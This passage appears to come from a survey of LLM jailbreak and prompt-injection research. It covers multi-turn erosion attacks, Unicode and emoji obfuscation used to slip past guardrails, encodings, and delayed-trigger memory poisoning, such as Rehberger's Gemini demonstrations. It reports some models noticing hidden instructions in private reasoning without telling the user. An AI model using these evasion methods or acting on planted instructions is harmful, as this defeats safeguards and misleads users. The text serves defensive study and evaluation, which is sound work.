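Li and colleagues warn that the human and automated attacks are not directly comparable. Their red-teamers had judgement, time and several turns, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but no group of red-teamers was limited to a single message, so we can't tell from the study how much the extra turns helped.

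Not all the successes came from erosion, either. The red-teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, and of the 124 successes against circuit breakers, 32 relied mainly on a series of harmless-looking turns and 40 on direct requests. The study is strong evidence that single-message tests had made these defences look much safer than they were, but weaker evidence about erosion in particular.

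Cisco, which sells AI security products, automated both the single-prompt and multi-turn attacks in a similar comparison. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo hold conversations with the models, usually of five to ten turns, adjusting its messages to their replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks had worked.

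Single prompts succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and conversations 64.2%. The rate for conversations ranged from 25.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% for Mistral Large 2. In Cisco's figures for individual models, conversations succeeded 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single prompts, though Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold. Cisco attributes Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may sometimes have failed to follow the conversation.

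Cisco reports gradual escalation and task splitting separately. Their success rates differ by less than seven percentage points for any one model, but vary by about seventy between models. Perhaps GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote similar conversations for both strategies, or perhaps the chance to adjust after a refusal mattered more than the strategy. The single prompts came from a fixed database and allowed no follow-up, so the test compares a persistent attacker with one who gives up after one message. A longer conversation doesn't always favour the attacker. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. Three Amazon models resisted them better than single prompts.

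### More turns or more tries?

Repeated attempts could explain much of this without any erosion, because a ten-turn conversation may give the attacker ten chances. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit an earlier paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), with raising the question of whether the conversation history is necessary.

If every try independently had Cisco's average 13.1% chance of success, at least one of eight tries would succeed about 67% of the time, slightly more often than Cisco's conversations did. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but Cisco's test can't rule out that most of the gap between single tries and conversations came from having more chances.

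Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how far the success of five automated methods depended on large numbers of tries and lenient judges. They first ran each method on 159 harmful requests much as its designers had intended, with up to 50 messages per request. They then allowed at most ten messages, with no fresh starts. They also recounted the successes, accepting only those on which three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o:

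| Method | Original settings | At most ten messages | Three judges agree | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Crescendo rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. ActorBreaker can switch to a new approach when one fails, and its success rate fell by more than half when it was allowed fewer messages. Foot-in-the-Door, an automated method separate from Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts, lost most of its success because the other judges rejected results that its own judge had accepted. On GPT-5, with both limits in place, Crescendo succeeded 18.3% of the time and X-Teaming 25.2%.

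The sceptic is right about some of these methods, but Crescendo doesn't need a large budget. The limited setting still allowed retries, and Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who sends ten separate messages in ten fresh chats. Luo and Han provide some evidence on this, since fifteen attempts at each plain request succeeded for only 7% of the requests on GPT-4o. Repeating a plain request is clearly much weaker than Crescendo, even allowing for the different sets of requests, but repeating a good single-message jailbreak might come closer.

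Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the methods. Success fell substantially when they replaced Crescendo's way of writing each message in response to the model's last reply. This supports the idea that building on the replies matters. Chance variation also helped. X-Teaming plans a new strategy for every run, but Crescendo did about as well after enough runs using a single strategy with some randomness in the wording. Combining Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying beat both methods on 19 of 21 models.

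*MultiBreak (2026)* compares multi-turn and single-message attacks with the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each, and finds that the multi-turn attacks expose more weaknesses. A separate model generated the single-message attacks, so prompt quality may explain part of the difference. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment is stronger evidence that conversation history matters. The final request was identical and had one chance in each condition, so extra tries can hardly explain the rise from 0.7% to 33.5%. History has its own effect on some models, but the large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn tests often include the effect of extra tries too.

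### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated multi-turn attacks usually rely on their own judge model. Suppose someone uses an attack tool to get a discount from the shop's chatbot. After each reply, the judge scores how close the chatbot has come to granting the discount, and the tool uses the score to write its next message. Gong and colleagues designed D-Judge to corrupt that score.

D-Judge uses a small language model to reword every reply before the user receives it. The rewrite is meant to keep the same meaning but look more harmful to the attacker's judge. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other, and D-Judge tries again if they don't. At the shop, it might reword a plain statement about last January's prices to sound more like an offer. The attacker's tool may then stop because its judge has reported success, or keep trying an approach that isn't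 working.

Across the five attacks on GPT-4o, D-Judge cut the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's reply, before any rewording, met the attacker's goal at the end of the attack. This kept any judge fooled by D-Judge from distorting the count.

Part of D-Judge's protection came from attacks stopping too soon. X-Teaming, the most successful of the five attacks against it, worked 17.0% of the time. When X-Teaming had to continue after its judge reported success, the rate rose to 30.8%, still well below the 73.0% it achieved with no defence. The success rate also depended on which model the attacker used as the judge. In another test, X-Teaming succeeded against D-Judge 6.4% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4.

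The rewording also affects ordinary users. On a general test of conversation, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though the model followed precise instructions almost as well as before. Gong and colleagues point out that a language model scores the conversation test, and the rewording may distort its scores. D-Judge also takes about 5.4 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. With the average of 1.5 rewrites per reply in normal use, a 300-token reply would take about two and a half seconds longer.

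Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop someone who perfects an attack on another model and then uses the prompts on the shop's chatbot. It should also do little against a person who reads the replies, like Scale AI's red-teamers. The rewording is meant to preserve the meaning of the replies, so if the chatbot quotes £28 for the kettle, the customer should still see that price.

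## Disguised text: Unicode characters and encodings

Erosion hides a request by spreading it over many messages. Obfuscation can hide one in a single message by changing its written form so that a filter fails to recognise it but the model still understands it. This works because people, filters and models process the same text differently. A person sees shapes on a screen. A filter processes characters or, if it is a classifier, short pieces of text called tokens. The model also processes tokens, but it has learned from so much misspelt and oddly formatted writing that it can often recover the meaning.

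### Characters, tokens and normalisation

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each character its own number, called a code point. The Latin letter "a" is 97, while the Cyrillic "a" used in Russian is 1072. Most fonts draw the two identically, so a person can't tell them apart, but a program that compares the numbers treats them as different letters.

Before a language model or trained classifier processes text, a program called a tokeniser usually cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A common word usually has its own token. The tokeniser splits an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces or, in some systems, replaces it with a marker for "unknown". A filter and the model it protects often use different tokenisers, so they may split the same message differently.

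Unicode also has several ways to write some characters. An "é" can be one code point, or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form, so a search for "café" finds both versions. Stronger normalisation also converts the wide Latin letters common in Chinese and Japanese typography into ordinary ones.

### Ways to disguise "bread"

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop wants to stop questions about baking and adds "bread" to the chatbot's list of blocked words. A customer can get past the list by typing the word with a Cyrillic "a", because one of the five numbers that encode its letters no longer matches. Researchers call such look-alike letters homoglyphs.

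The customer could also put an invisible character between the "r" and the "e". The word still looks like "bread", but it now has six characters. Unicode includes some invisible characters to control how neighbouring letters join, and others to set the direction of the text where Arabic or Hebrew meets English.

A trained classifier may fail on the same tricks for a different reason. The word "bread" probably appeared many times in its training data as a single token. With the Cyrillic letter, the tokeniser might produce "br", a lone foreign letter and "ad", a sequence that was rare in training. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this effect on a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes got 13% of the texts past the detector, and replacing 20% got 41% past it. Replacing more than 20% made almost no further difference.

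An emoji can also carry hidden data. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that adjust the look of the character before them. A long string of these after a single emoji can encode a message, while the screen shows only the emoji. Language model tokenisers generally keep the string.

Encodings and ciphers go further by replacing the whole word. If the customer moves each letter one place along the alphabet, "bread" becomes "csfbe". Removing stray characters won't recover the word, because a reader has to know the rule or work it out. Encodings such as Morse code and Base64, which email systems use to send files as plain characters, follow public rules, but someone can invent a cipher for a single conversation. Text hidden behind an emoji is also encoded, though a defender can delete it along with other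 invisible characters.

### Six guardrails under test

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) brought together attacks using look-alikes, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. A single change could seriously damage a vulnerable system's performance, and three could make most systems useless. The systems tested included commercial products from Microsoft and Google. Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had tested invisible characters alone. It notes that criminals were already putting them inside phishing links in 2018 to get past Microsoft's email security. Later studies of filters build on *Bad Characters*, and its methods are now a standard test in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses.

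*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve character methods against six guardrails, the vendors' term for filters placed around a language model. The tests used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, and an attack counted as a success if the guardrail labelled the altered text harmless. For each guardrail, the table compares the average success rate across the twelve methods with the share of unaltered attacks that the guardrail missed.

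| Guardrail | Plain injections missed | Disguised injections missed | Plain jailbreaks missed | Disguised jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 10.3% | 60.2% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | not tested | not tested |
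| Nvidia NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 12.8% | 72.5% |

The miss rates on plain attacks matter because disguises can add few misses to a guardrail that already misses most attacks. Protect AI v1 missed more than half of the plain injections, while Vijil's and Meta's guardrails caught nearly every one, so the disguises caused almost all of Vijil's and Meta's failures. Only Protect AI v2 held up well against the disguises. Most of its misses came from two methods, hiding text behind an emoji and hiding it in another set of invisible characters called Unicode tags.

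Hiding text behind an emoji got past every guardrail every time. Swapping letters for numbers succeeded for 81.2% of injections and 94.6% of jailbreaks. Look-alike characters, accents, invisible spacing and wide letters mostly succeeded between 44% and 76% of the time. Deleting random characters worked least often, for 26.8% of injections and 8.0% of jailbreaks.

Hackett and colleagues also tried replacing the words that most influenced a classifier's decision with synonyms or misspellings. This nearly reversed the results for injections. Protect AI v2 now missed 67.9% of the injections, and Meta's guardrail missed only 2.8%. No guardrail was strong against both kinds of change, so a buyer who tested only one kind could easily choose a guardrail that is weak against the other.

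A message that gets past the guardrail also has to work on the model, and the researchers say they did not measure this rigorously. Whether the message works matters most for invisible text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to answer with a different word. With no hint and no tools, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both the tool and an explanation of how to decode the text, the most susceptible models followed the instruction 98% to 100% of the time.

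An invisible instruction on a web page would therefore probably achieve little by itself. A jailbreaker has an advantage because they can explain how to decode the text in the same message. But a filter that can't read the hidden text could still detect the suspicious explanation. Graves did not test the variation-selector method, so it is unclear whether Hackett's perfect score for emoji would translate into successful jailbreaks.

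### Extra letters and emoji

Some disguises need no unusual characters. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) put an ordinary letter in front of the words that most influenced a classifier. If the kettle customer types "abread", people and most models can still guess the word. Whether the classifier recognises it depends partly on its tokeniser.

WordPiece, a common type of tokeniser, works from left to right and takes the longest matching piece on its list each time. It might split "abread" into "ab" and "read", so the classifier never receives "bread". Byte pair encoding (BPE) merges neighbouring characters into pieces according to learned rules, and can make the same mistake. A Unigram tokeniser chooses the most probable way to split the word, which is more likely to be "a" and "bread".

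Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers, three per task, on 1,000 texts per task. They also tested a defence that splits the text with a Unigram tokeniser before the classifier's own tokeniser converts the pieces. The table shows how often the extra letters made a classifier miss a text it had caught without them.

| Task | WordPiece | WordPiece with defence | BPE | BPE with defence | Unigram |
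|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Spam | 78.9% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 76.1% | 22.9% | 25.3% | 18.9% | 0% |

The effect was much larger on spam and toxicity filters than on prompt-injection detectors. The classifiers also differed in more than their tokenisers, so comparing them can't show that Unigram was the reason for the perfect resistance. The defence is better evidence of Unigram's role, because it left each classifier unchanged and altered only how the text reached it. A good tokeniser doesn't guarantee a good filter, since the Unigram prompt-injection detector resisted every altered text but had caught only 35.6% of the originals.

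Misleading an output filter is harder because the model, rather than the attacker, writes the replies. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024) gets round this by having the model insert emoji into the words of its own answer. In a reply about baking, a smiling face might split "bread" into "br" and "ead", so the filter receives fragments of the word. The cheerful symbol may also make the reply look more innocent.

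In one test, ten language models judged whether GPT-3.5's replies to 552 jailbreak prompts were unsafe. The average share marked unsafe fell from 62.4% to 50.4% when the replies contained emoji. The share fell from 58.3% to 25.0% for ShieldLM, an open model built to detect unsafe replies, but only from 84.1% to 77.5% for GPT-4, and it rose slightly for DeepSeek's model. However, GPT-3.5 had to write new replies for the emoji version, and some of these may have been less harmful.

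A second test avoided that problem by inserting emoji into 1,432 existing harmful replies. The average share that four open judges marked unsafe fell from 83% to 41%, but the share rose for all four commercial judges. In a separate comparison, emoji with hostile meanings often made the commercial judges more likely to mark replies unsafe. The open judges seem to have depended heavily on familiar tokens, whereas the commercial ones could usually read the broken words and may have treated the odd formatting as a warning sign.

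An emoji can also replace a word, as in "how to bake a 🍞". In *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues rewrote 520 harmful requests this way and added playful symbols. GPT-4o's answers received the highest harm rating for 65.8% of the rewritten requests and none of the originals. When the researchers turned the emoji back into words but kept the new phrasing, the rate was 14.0%, so the symbols accounted for most of the increase.

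When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 100 requests with emoji in place of the sensitive words, it classified 87 as harmful. The emoji seem to have made the model less likely to refuse requests it could identify as harmful, as role-play did in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues. The size of the effect is less certain for small models. The rewritten requests succeeded 28.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, but *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Gopinadh and Hussain, 2026) reports a success rate of only 6% on the same model with a separate set of 50 prompts.

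### Cleaning the text

Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems should clean their input, as other software does. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a thorough cleaning step for a detector of AI-written text. The cleaning step replaces look-alike characters using a prepared table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, applies standard normalisation, removes accents, and deletes invisible formatting characters.

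Look-alike characters need a separate mapping table because standard normalisation does not change them. It merges different ways of writing the same character, but the Cyrillic "a" is a different letter from the Latin "a", and converting it everywhere would corrupt Russian text. Standard normalisation also leaves most invisible characters in place. The table below shows what each disguise requires.

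| Disguise | Does standard normalisation fix it? | What else helps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide letters | Yes, in its stronger form | Nothing more needed | Loses typographic distinctions |
| Look-alike letters | No | A table of equivalents | No table covers them all |
| Invisible characters | No | Deleting them | Some writing needs them |
| Extra letters or emoji inside words | No | A better tokeniser or more varied training | Resembles ordinary typing errors |
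| Encodings and ciphers | No | Decoding before filtering | The filter may not know the rule |

Tables of look-alikes are never complete. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites researchers who found no tool that could convert every look-alike to its Latin equivalent. A system could turn the text into an image and read it back with character recognition, but this adds processing to every message. The gaps in the tables matter less because the attacker also needs the model to understand the disguised text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes but not all, so a very obscure one may get past the filter but be unreadable to the model too.

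Deleting invisible characters can damage harmless text. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, removes several zero-width characters wherever they occur, including joiners. Graves warns that Indic scripts and some emoji need joiners. In Hindi, for example, they affect how letters combine, and a family emoji can be several person emoji linked by joiners. Removing accents also causes problems, since it makes the French words for "peach" (*pêche*) and "sin" (*péché*) identical.

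The shop can avoid much of this damage by cleaning only the filter's copy of the message and sending the original to the model. This works for look-alike characters, because the filter can then read what the customer meant. Hidden text, however, would disappear from the filter's copy and still reach the model, so the shop has to remove it from both copies or block the message.

Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages create, rather than deleting every character of a certain class. In one scheme tested, a twelve-character instruction needed 96 invisible characters. Ordinary Hindi words and family emoji also use invisible joiners, but not in runs that long, so a filter could remove the long runs without deleting legitimate joiners.

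Cleaning the training data can make a detector worse. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning removed the disguised examples its detector could have learned from. The final version of the detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

### Recent tests in Russian and Chinese

Most of the tests so far used English, where an unexpected Cyrillic letter is easy to flag. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested fifteen guardrails, including their own product, on Russian requests. They disguised the text in eight ways, such as writing Russian in Latin letters or typing it with the keyboard set to the wrong language. When the text was disguised, the share of harmful requests missed rose by 6 to 19 percentage points for twelve of the guardrails.

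The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer harmful requests but blocked more harmless ones. The largest version's false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. The researchers trained their own guardrail on five of the eight disguises, but it still blocked 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard setting, compared with 1.6% of plain ones. People often type with the wrong setting by accident, so blocking every such message would be a poor defence.

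A writer can disguise Chinese text by splitting a character into its visible components, much as "rn" can pass for "m" in English, or by substituting similar shapes from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified Chinese posts altered in these ways. The share of harmful posts missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable posts wrongly marked harmful rose by 4.7 points. The models still correctly classified about three-quarters of the posts they had got right in their original form.

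Two human annotators correctly identified the original character in 99.1% of attempts, although they saw each altered character without context. Changing the words that made a post harmful impaired the models' classification more than changing the words around them. The weakness is moderate, since the models still classified most posts correctly. Standard normalisation would not remove it, because the components are usually legitimate characters themselves.

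Character tricks are a partly solved engineering problem. Invisible text is close to solved, because the Unicode standard lists every character and a defender can check for suspicious runs of invisible ones. Lookup tables can handle the common look-alikes in English. Split characters, extra letters and wrong keyboard settings all use ordinary symbols, so a filter has to learn to recognise the disguised words, which tends to produce some false positives.

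### When the filter can't decode the message

Encodings are harder to clean up because the encoded text has no recognisable word to repair. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alikes, invisible characters and wide letters, but missed instructions in Base64 and in the codes that web addresses use for special characters. A decoder for each would fix those two cases, but if someone applies one encoding on top of another, the scanner has to keep decoding and checking until the text stops changing.

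That approach works for public encodings, but a defender can't install a decoder for a cipher that a user has just invented. Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block harmless requests. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky uses of encoding with harmless ones, such as a request to decode a greeting in Base64 or a question about why web addresses write a space as "%20". Even a test for stray numbers inside words could block a customer asking about order A7B3D.

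The model's ability to decode the disguised text limits these attacks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped a simple letter-shifting cipher from its results because none of the small models it tested could decode it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tried that cipher, Base64 and the removal of all vowels on five small open models, with an average success rate of 1.3%. Nearly all the successes came from removing vowels, which leaves words partly readable, as in "brd".

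More capable models can decode more encodings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. This fits a 2023 warning by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that a model's abilities might outgrow its safety training. Anthropic's deployed classifier still stopped most of the encodings. A few complex ciphers often got past it, but they made the models' answers much less accurate.

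*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that obfuscation, including ciphers and foreign languages, sometimes succeeded on all seven models tested, including four on which plain requests never succeeded.

The obvious remedy is to have a capable model decode each message before the filter reads it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on two small open models that accept text and images. The tests used eleven disguises, including text encodings and pictures of text, and counted a request as successful if any of the eleven worked. With the best filter alone, 66% of requests succeeded against one model and 82% against the other. With decoding added, the figures were 68% and 70%, so it helped only the second model.

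Decoding stopped many of the disguises individually, but different disguises worked for different requests, so an attacker who could choose among them usually still had one that worked. Decoding could also lose information. Most filters blocked harmful requests in plain language 97.4% of the time, but blocked the same requests written as computer code only 43.4% of the time. When the system turned the code back into a short plain request, the filters blocked 18% to 27%, presumably because the summary had lost the harmful details.

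Checking both the original and the decoded text reduced the overall attack success rate to between 43% and 69%, depending on the filter. With all but the most lenient filter, the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and one of the models refused about a quarter of them even without a filter, so ordinary customers would be refused less often, though still far too often for most services.

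A defence can also look for harm inside the model, after the model has decoded the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tested them on five simple ciphers. Once the researchers had taught the model to read the ciphers, a probe ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 98.85% of the time, compared with 99.90% for plain text. Such a probe needs no separate decoder, because it uses the meaning the model has already recovered. It does need access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its chatbot from another company is unlikely to have.

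## Delayed triggers

A delayed trigger separates when the model reads an instruction from when the instruction takes effect, so the text can stay in plain English, unlike with obfuscation. Someone plants the instruction, it stays inactive until a condition is met, and then the model acts on it.

Suppose a supplier sends a kettle shop a product sheet for the shop's chatbot to read. Among the details of wattage and cord length, the supplier has hidden an instruction to recommend its own brand whenever a customer mentions tea. The instruction has no effect while customers ask about toasters. When someone asks which kettle is best for tea, the chatbot recommends the supplier's brand. The customer asked an honest question and has no reason to suspect the answer.

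The condition could also be a date, a keyword or the user's next message. Many harmless instructions have the same form, such as a customer asking the chatbot to mention any sale that starts before Christmas, so a filter can't just block every sentence that begins with "if" or "when".

### Where the instruction waits

In the simplest case, the instruction stays in the conversation. The model rereads the earlier messages each time it replies, so a line from a document it summarised ten minutes ago can still affect the next answer. The instruction normally stops having any effect once the user closes the chat.

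Many assistants also have a persistent memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over from one chat to the next. An instruction that gets into this store can remain long after the conversation ends. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tested attacks on four common memory systems, found that planted instructions could still work after 100 or more harmless sessions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on assistants powered by Google's Gemini, also distinguish short-term poisoning of a conversation from permanent poisoning of memory.

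A backdoor is in the model's trained weights, which makes it harder to remove than a stored note. The shop's owner can read the stored notes and delete the one about tea, but can't find a sentence to delete in the weights.

Most documented delayed triggers, including those in all the main tests below, are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

A user's own delayed instruction counts as a jailbreak if it gets that user something the safeguards should block. For example, a customer might tell the chatbot that "teapot" will mean "take thirty per cent off", chat about limescale for a while, and then type "teapot". The last message looks innocent, much as in multi-turn erosion. A filter that reads the whole conversation could still find the original instruction, unless the customer gave it in an earlier chat and the chatbot stored it in memory.

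The classification changes again if the chatbot pools what it learns from all its customers. A note planted by one customer could then affect another customer's chat, and for that second customer it is an injection. The attacker may not need to write anything that looks suspicious, since *MemIncept* describes a way to poison an agent's memory with harmless-looking queries that work together.

### What a single check misses

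A delayed trigger can get past a safeguard that checks only once. A check on the model's behaviour when it reads the planted text finds nothing, because the model has not yet done anything wrong. By the time the model acts, the latest message comes from the real user, so the action looks like something the user requested.

A filter that examines the planted text itself may also miss the attack, because a note saying that the user prefers a certain brand looks like any other preference. *MemPoison* (2026) tests attacks on several kinds of agent memory and reports that defences that check notes as the agent writes them become much weaker once the attack goes beyond planting a plainly corrupt note. Its harder cases include notes that stay dormant until the right context appears. An attacker can also encode the planted text, as in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025), or keep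 it encrypted until run time.

The US non-profit MITRE added the technique to *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in November 2025. According to the entry, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* (AML.T0094), attackers use delay to avoid detection and get round controls, particularly those that block certain tools only during the turn in which untrusted text arrives. MITRE labels the technique "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized", its label for techniques seen in real attacks.

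Conventional malware has also long used delayed triggers. Security products often run a suspicious program in isolation for a limited time, and MITRE's *Delay Execution* describes programs that wait until this automated analysis has finished.

### Two reports on Gemini

The best-known case comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red. As a protection, Google had stopped Gemini from opening the user's own emails and documents in the same turn after it read untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger. Gemini would still use less sensitive tools, such as flight and hotel search.

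Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini* showed in 2024 that the protection lasted for only one turn. Rehberger sent an email with an instruction for Gemini to follow at the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email without opening anything private. When the user asked another question, Gemini searched the user's files and displayed a document about cats. Rehberger had reported the problem to Google the previous November, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

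The cat document appeared only on the user's screen. To steal it, an attacker would also have needed to send the contents elsewhere, and Google had closed a known route that used links to images. According to Techzine, Google then took no further steps against delayed tool use, because nobody knew of another way to get the data out.

By the time of Rehberger's second report, Gemini had a persistent memory. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) used a document about Einstein with a planted instruction to save false information about the user. Gemini would normally refuse to save memories while processing an untrusted document, so the instruction told it to wait until the user gave an ordinary reply to a friendly question at the end of the summary. Gemini treated the reply as permission and recorded that the user was 102 years old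 and believed the earth was flat. It then gave the false age when answering a new test question.

Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Fudzilla quotes Google telling Ars Technica that the attack depended on tricking the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the planted material. But people use assistants to summarise documents they haven't read, and the only other thing the victim had to do was give a one-word reply.

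Google's view of the impact is easier to defend for Gemini as it was then. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the saved list, and a false age does limited damage. The same flaw would matter much more in an assistant that can send emails or spend money. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask before saving any memory, and before using any sensitive tool once untrusted text has entered the chat. This would extend Google's protection past the first turn, but everyone who summarises documents would face more interruptions.

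### Storing, retrieving and acting on a false memory

Rehberger's demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it works. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured this for "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The attacker has no access to the memory store and takes no part in the later chats.

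For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later chat and act on it. The researchers tested storage with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it was a working instruction for an agent, such as where to upload files. They tested retrieval and action with 400 of the false memories. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory, such as a question about kettles after a false memory about a kettle brand, and half were unrelated.

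The table gives the rates for related requests when the model itself selected what to store. A separate model selected which memories to retrieve. Newer releases have replaced several of the models.

| Model | Preferences: stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Working instructions: stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
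| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 stored almost every false preference but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false working instruction but acted on most of them once they were in its memory. Sonnet often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction. GPT-5.5 and Kimi sometimes noticed one in their private reasoning but answered without mentioning it, so the user may well open the same document again.

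Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of how often the whole attack works. Suppose 1,000 people each give GPT-5.5 a document with a false preference about kettles, and later ask it about kettles. It stores the preference for about 998 of them (99.8%), retrieves it for about 918 of those (92%), and acts on it for about 496 of those (54%). The whole attack therefore works roughly 50% of the time.

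This calculation assumes that the memories that get through one stage are typical of those used to measure the next, which may not be true. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages with memories they had directly asked the models to save, including some that the poisoned documents would have failed to plant. A model that rejects the most outrageous memories will store mainly plausible ones, and it may be more likely to act on those.

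The researchers also followed the planted memories through all three stages, which avoids the assumption. GPT-5.5 acted on the false preference in 58% of cases, somewhat more than estimated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the measured rate of 52% was higher than the estimate of 40%, partly because the model acted on 82.5% of the planted memories it retrieved, compared with 69% in the separate test. For GPT-5.4 and working instructions, the measured rate of 63% was lower than the estimate of 79%. Each measured rate comes from only 100 cases, so chance may explain part of these gaps.

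The attack rarely worked on unrelated requests, with measured end-to-end success rates of at most 1% for preferences and 5% for working instructions. The topic was in effect the trigger, and the attacker didn't need a secret word because an assistant with a good memory brings up relevant notes without being asked.

Some memory systems always fetch a fixed number of the most similar notes, however weak the similarity. When such a system fetched 15 notes from a store of 40 to 60, it included 34% to 44% of the false preferences even for unrelated requests. Fetching only five reduced this to 3% to 6%. But the system retrieved false working instructions at least 98% of the time with either limit.

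These rates come from a strong attack, which the researchers found by having one language model write candidate texts and another criticise the failures. A simpler attack, a fake customer review, planted false preferences less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude. On the other three models, it succeeded between 62% and 79% of the time. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public chat websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so this result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how often attacks succeed there.

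### Six defences against one stored instruction

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) compared six defences against a delayed trigger. The targets were AI agents that could search a company's documents, save notes to memory and send email. The documents included a fake company policy, planted by an attacker, that instructed the agents to copy outgoing emails to an outside address.

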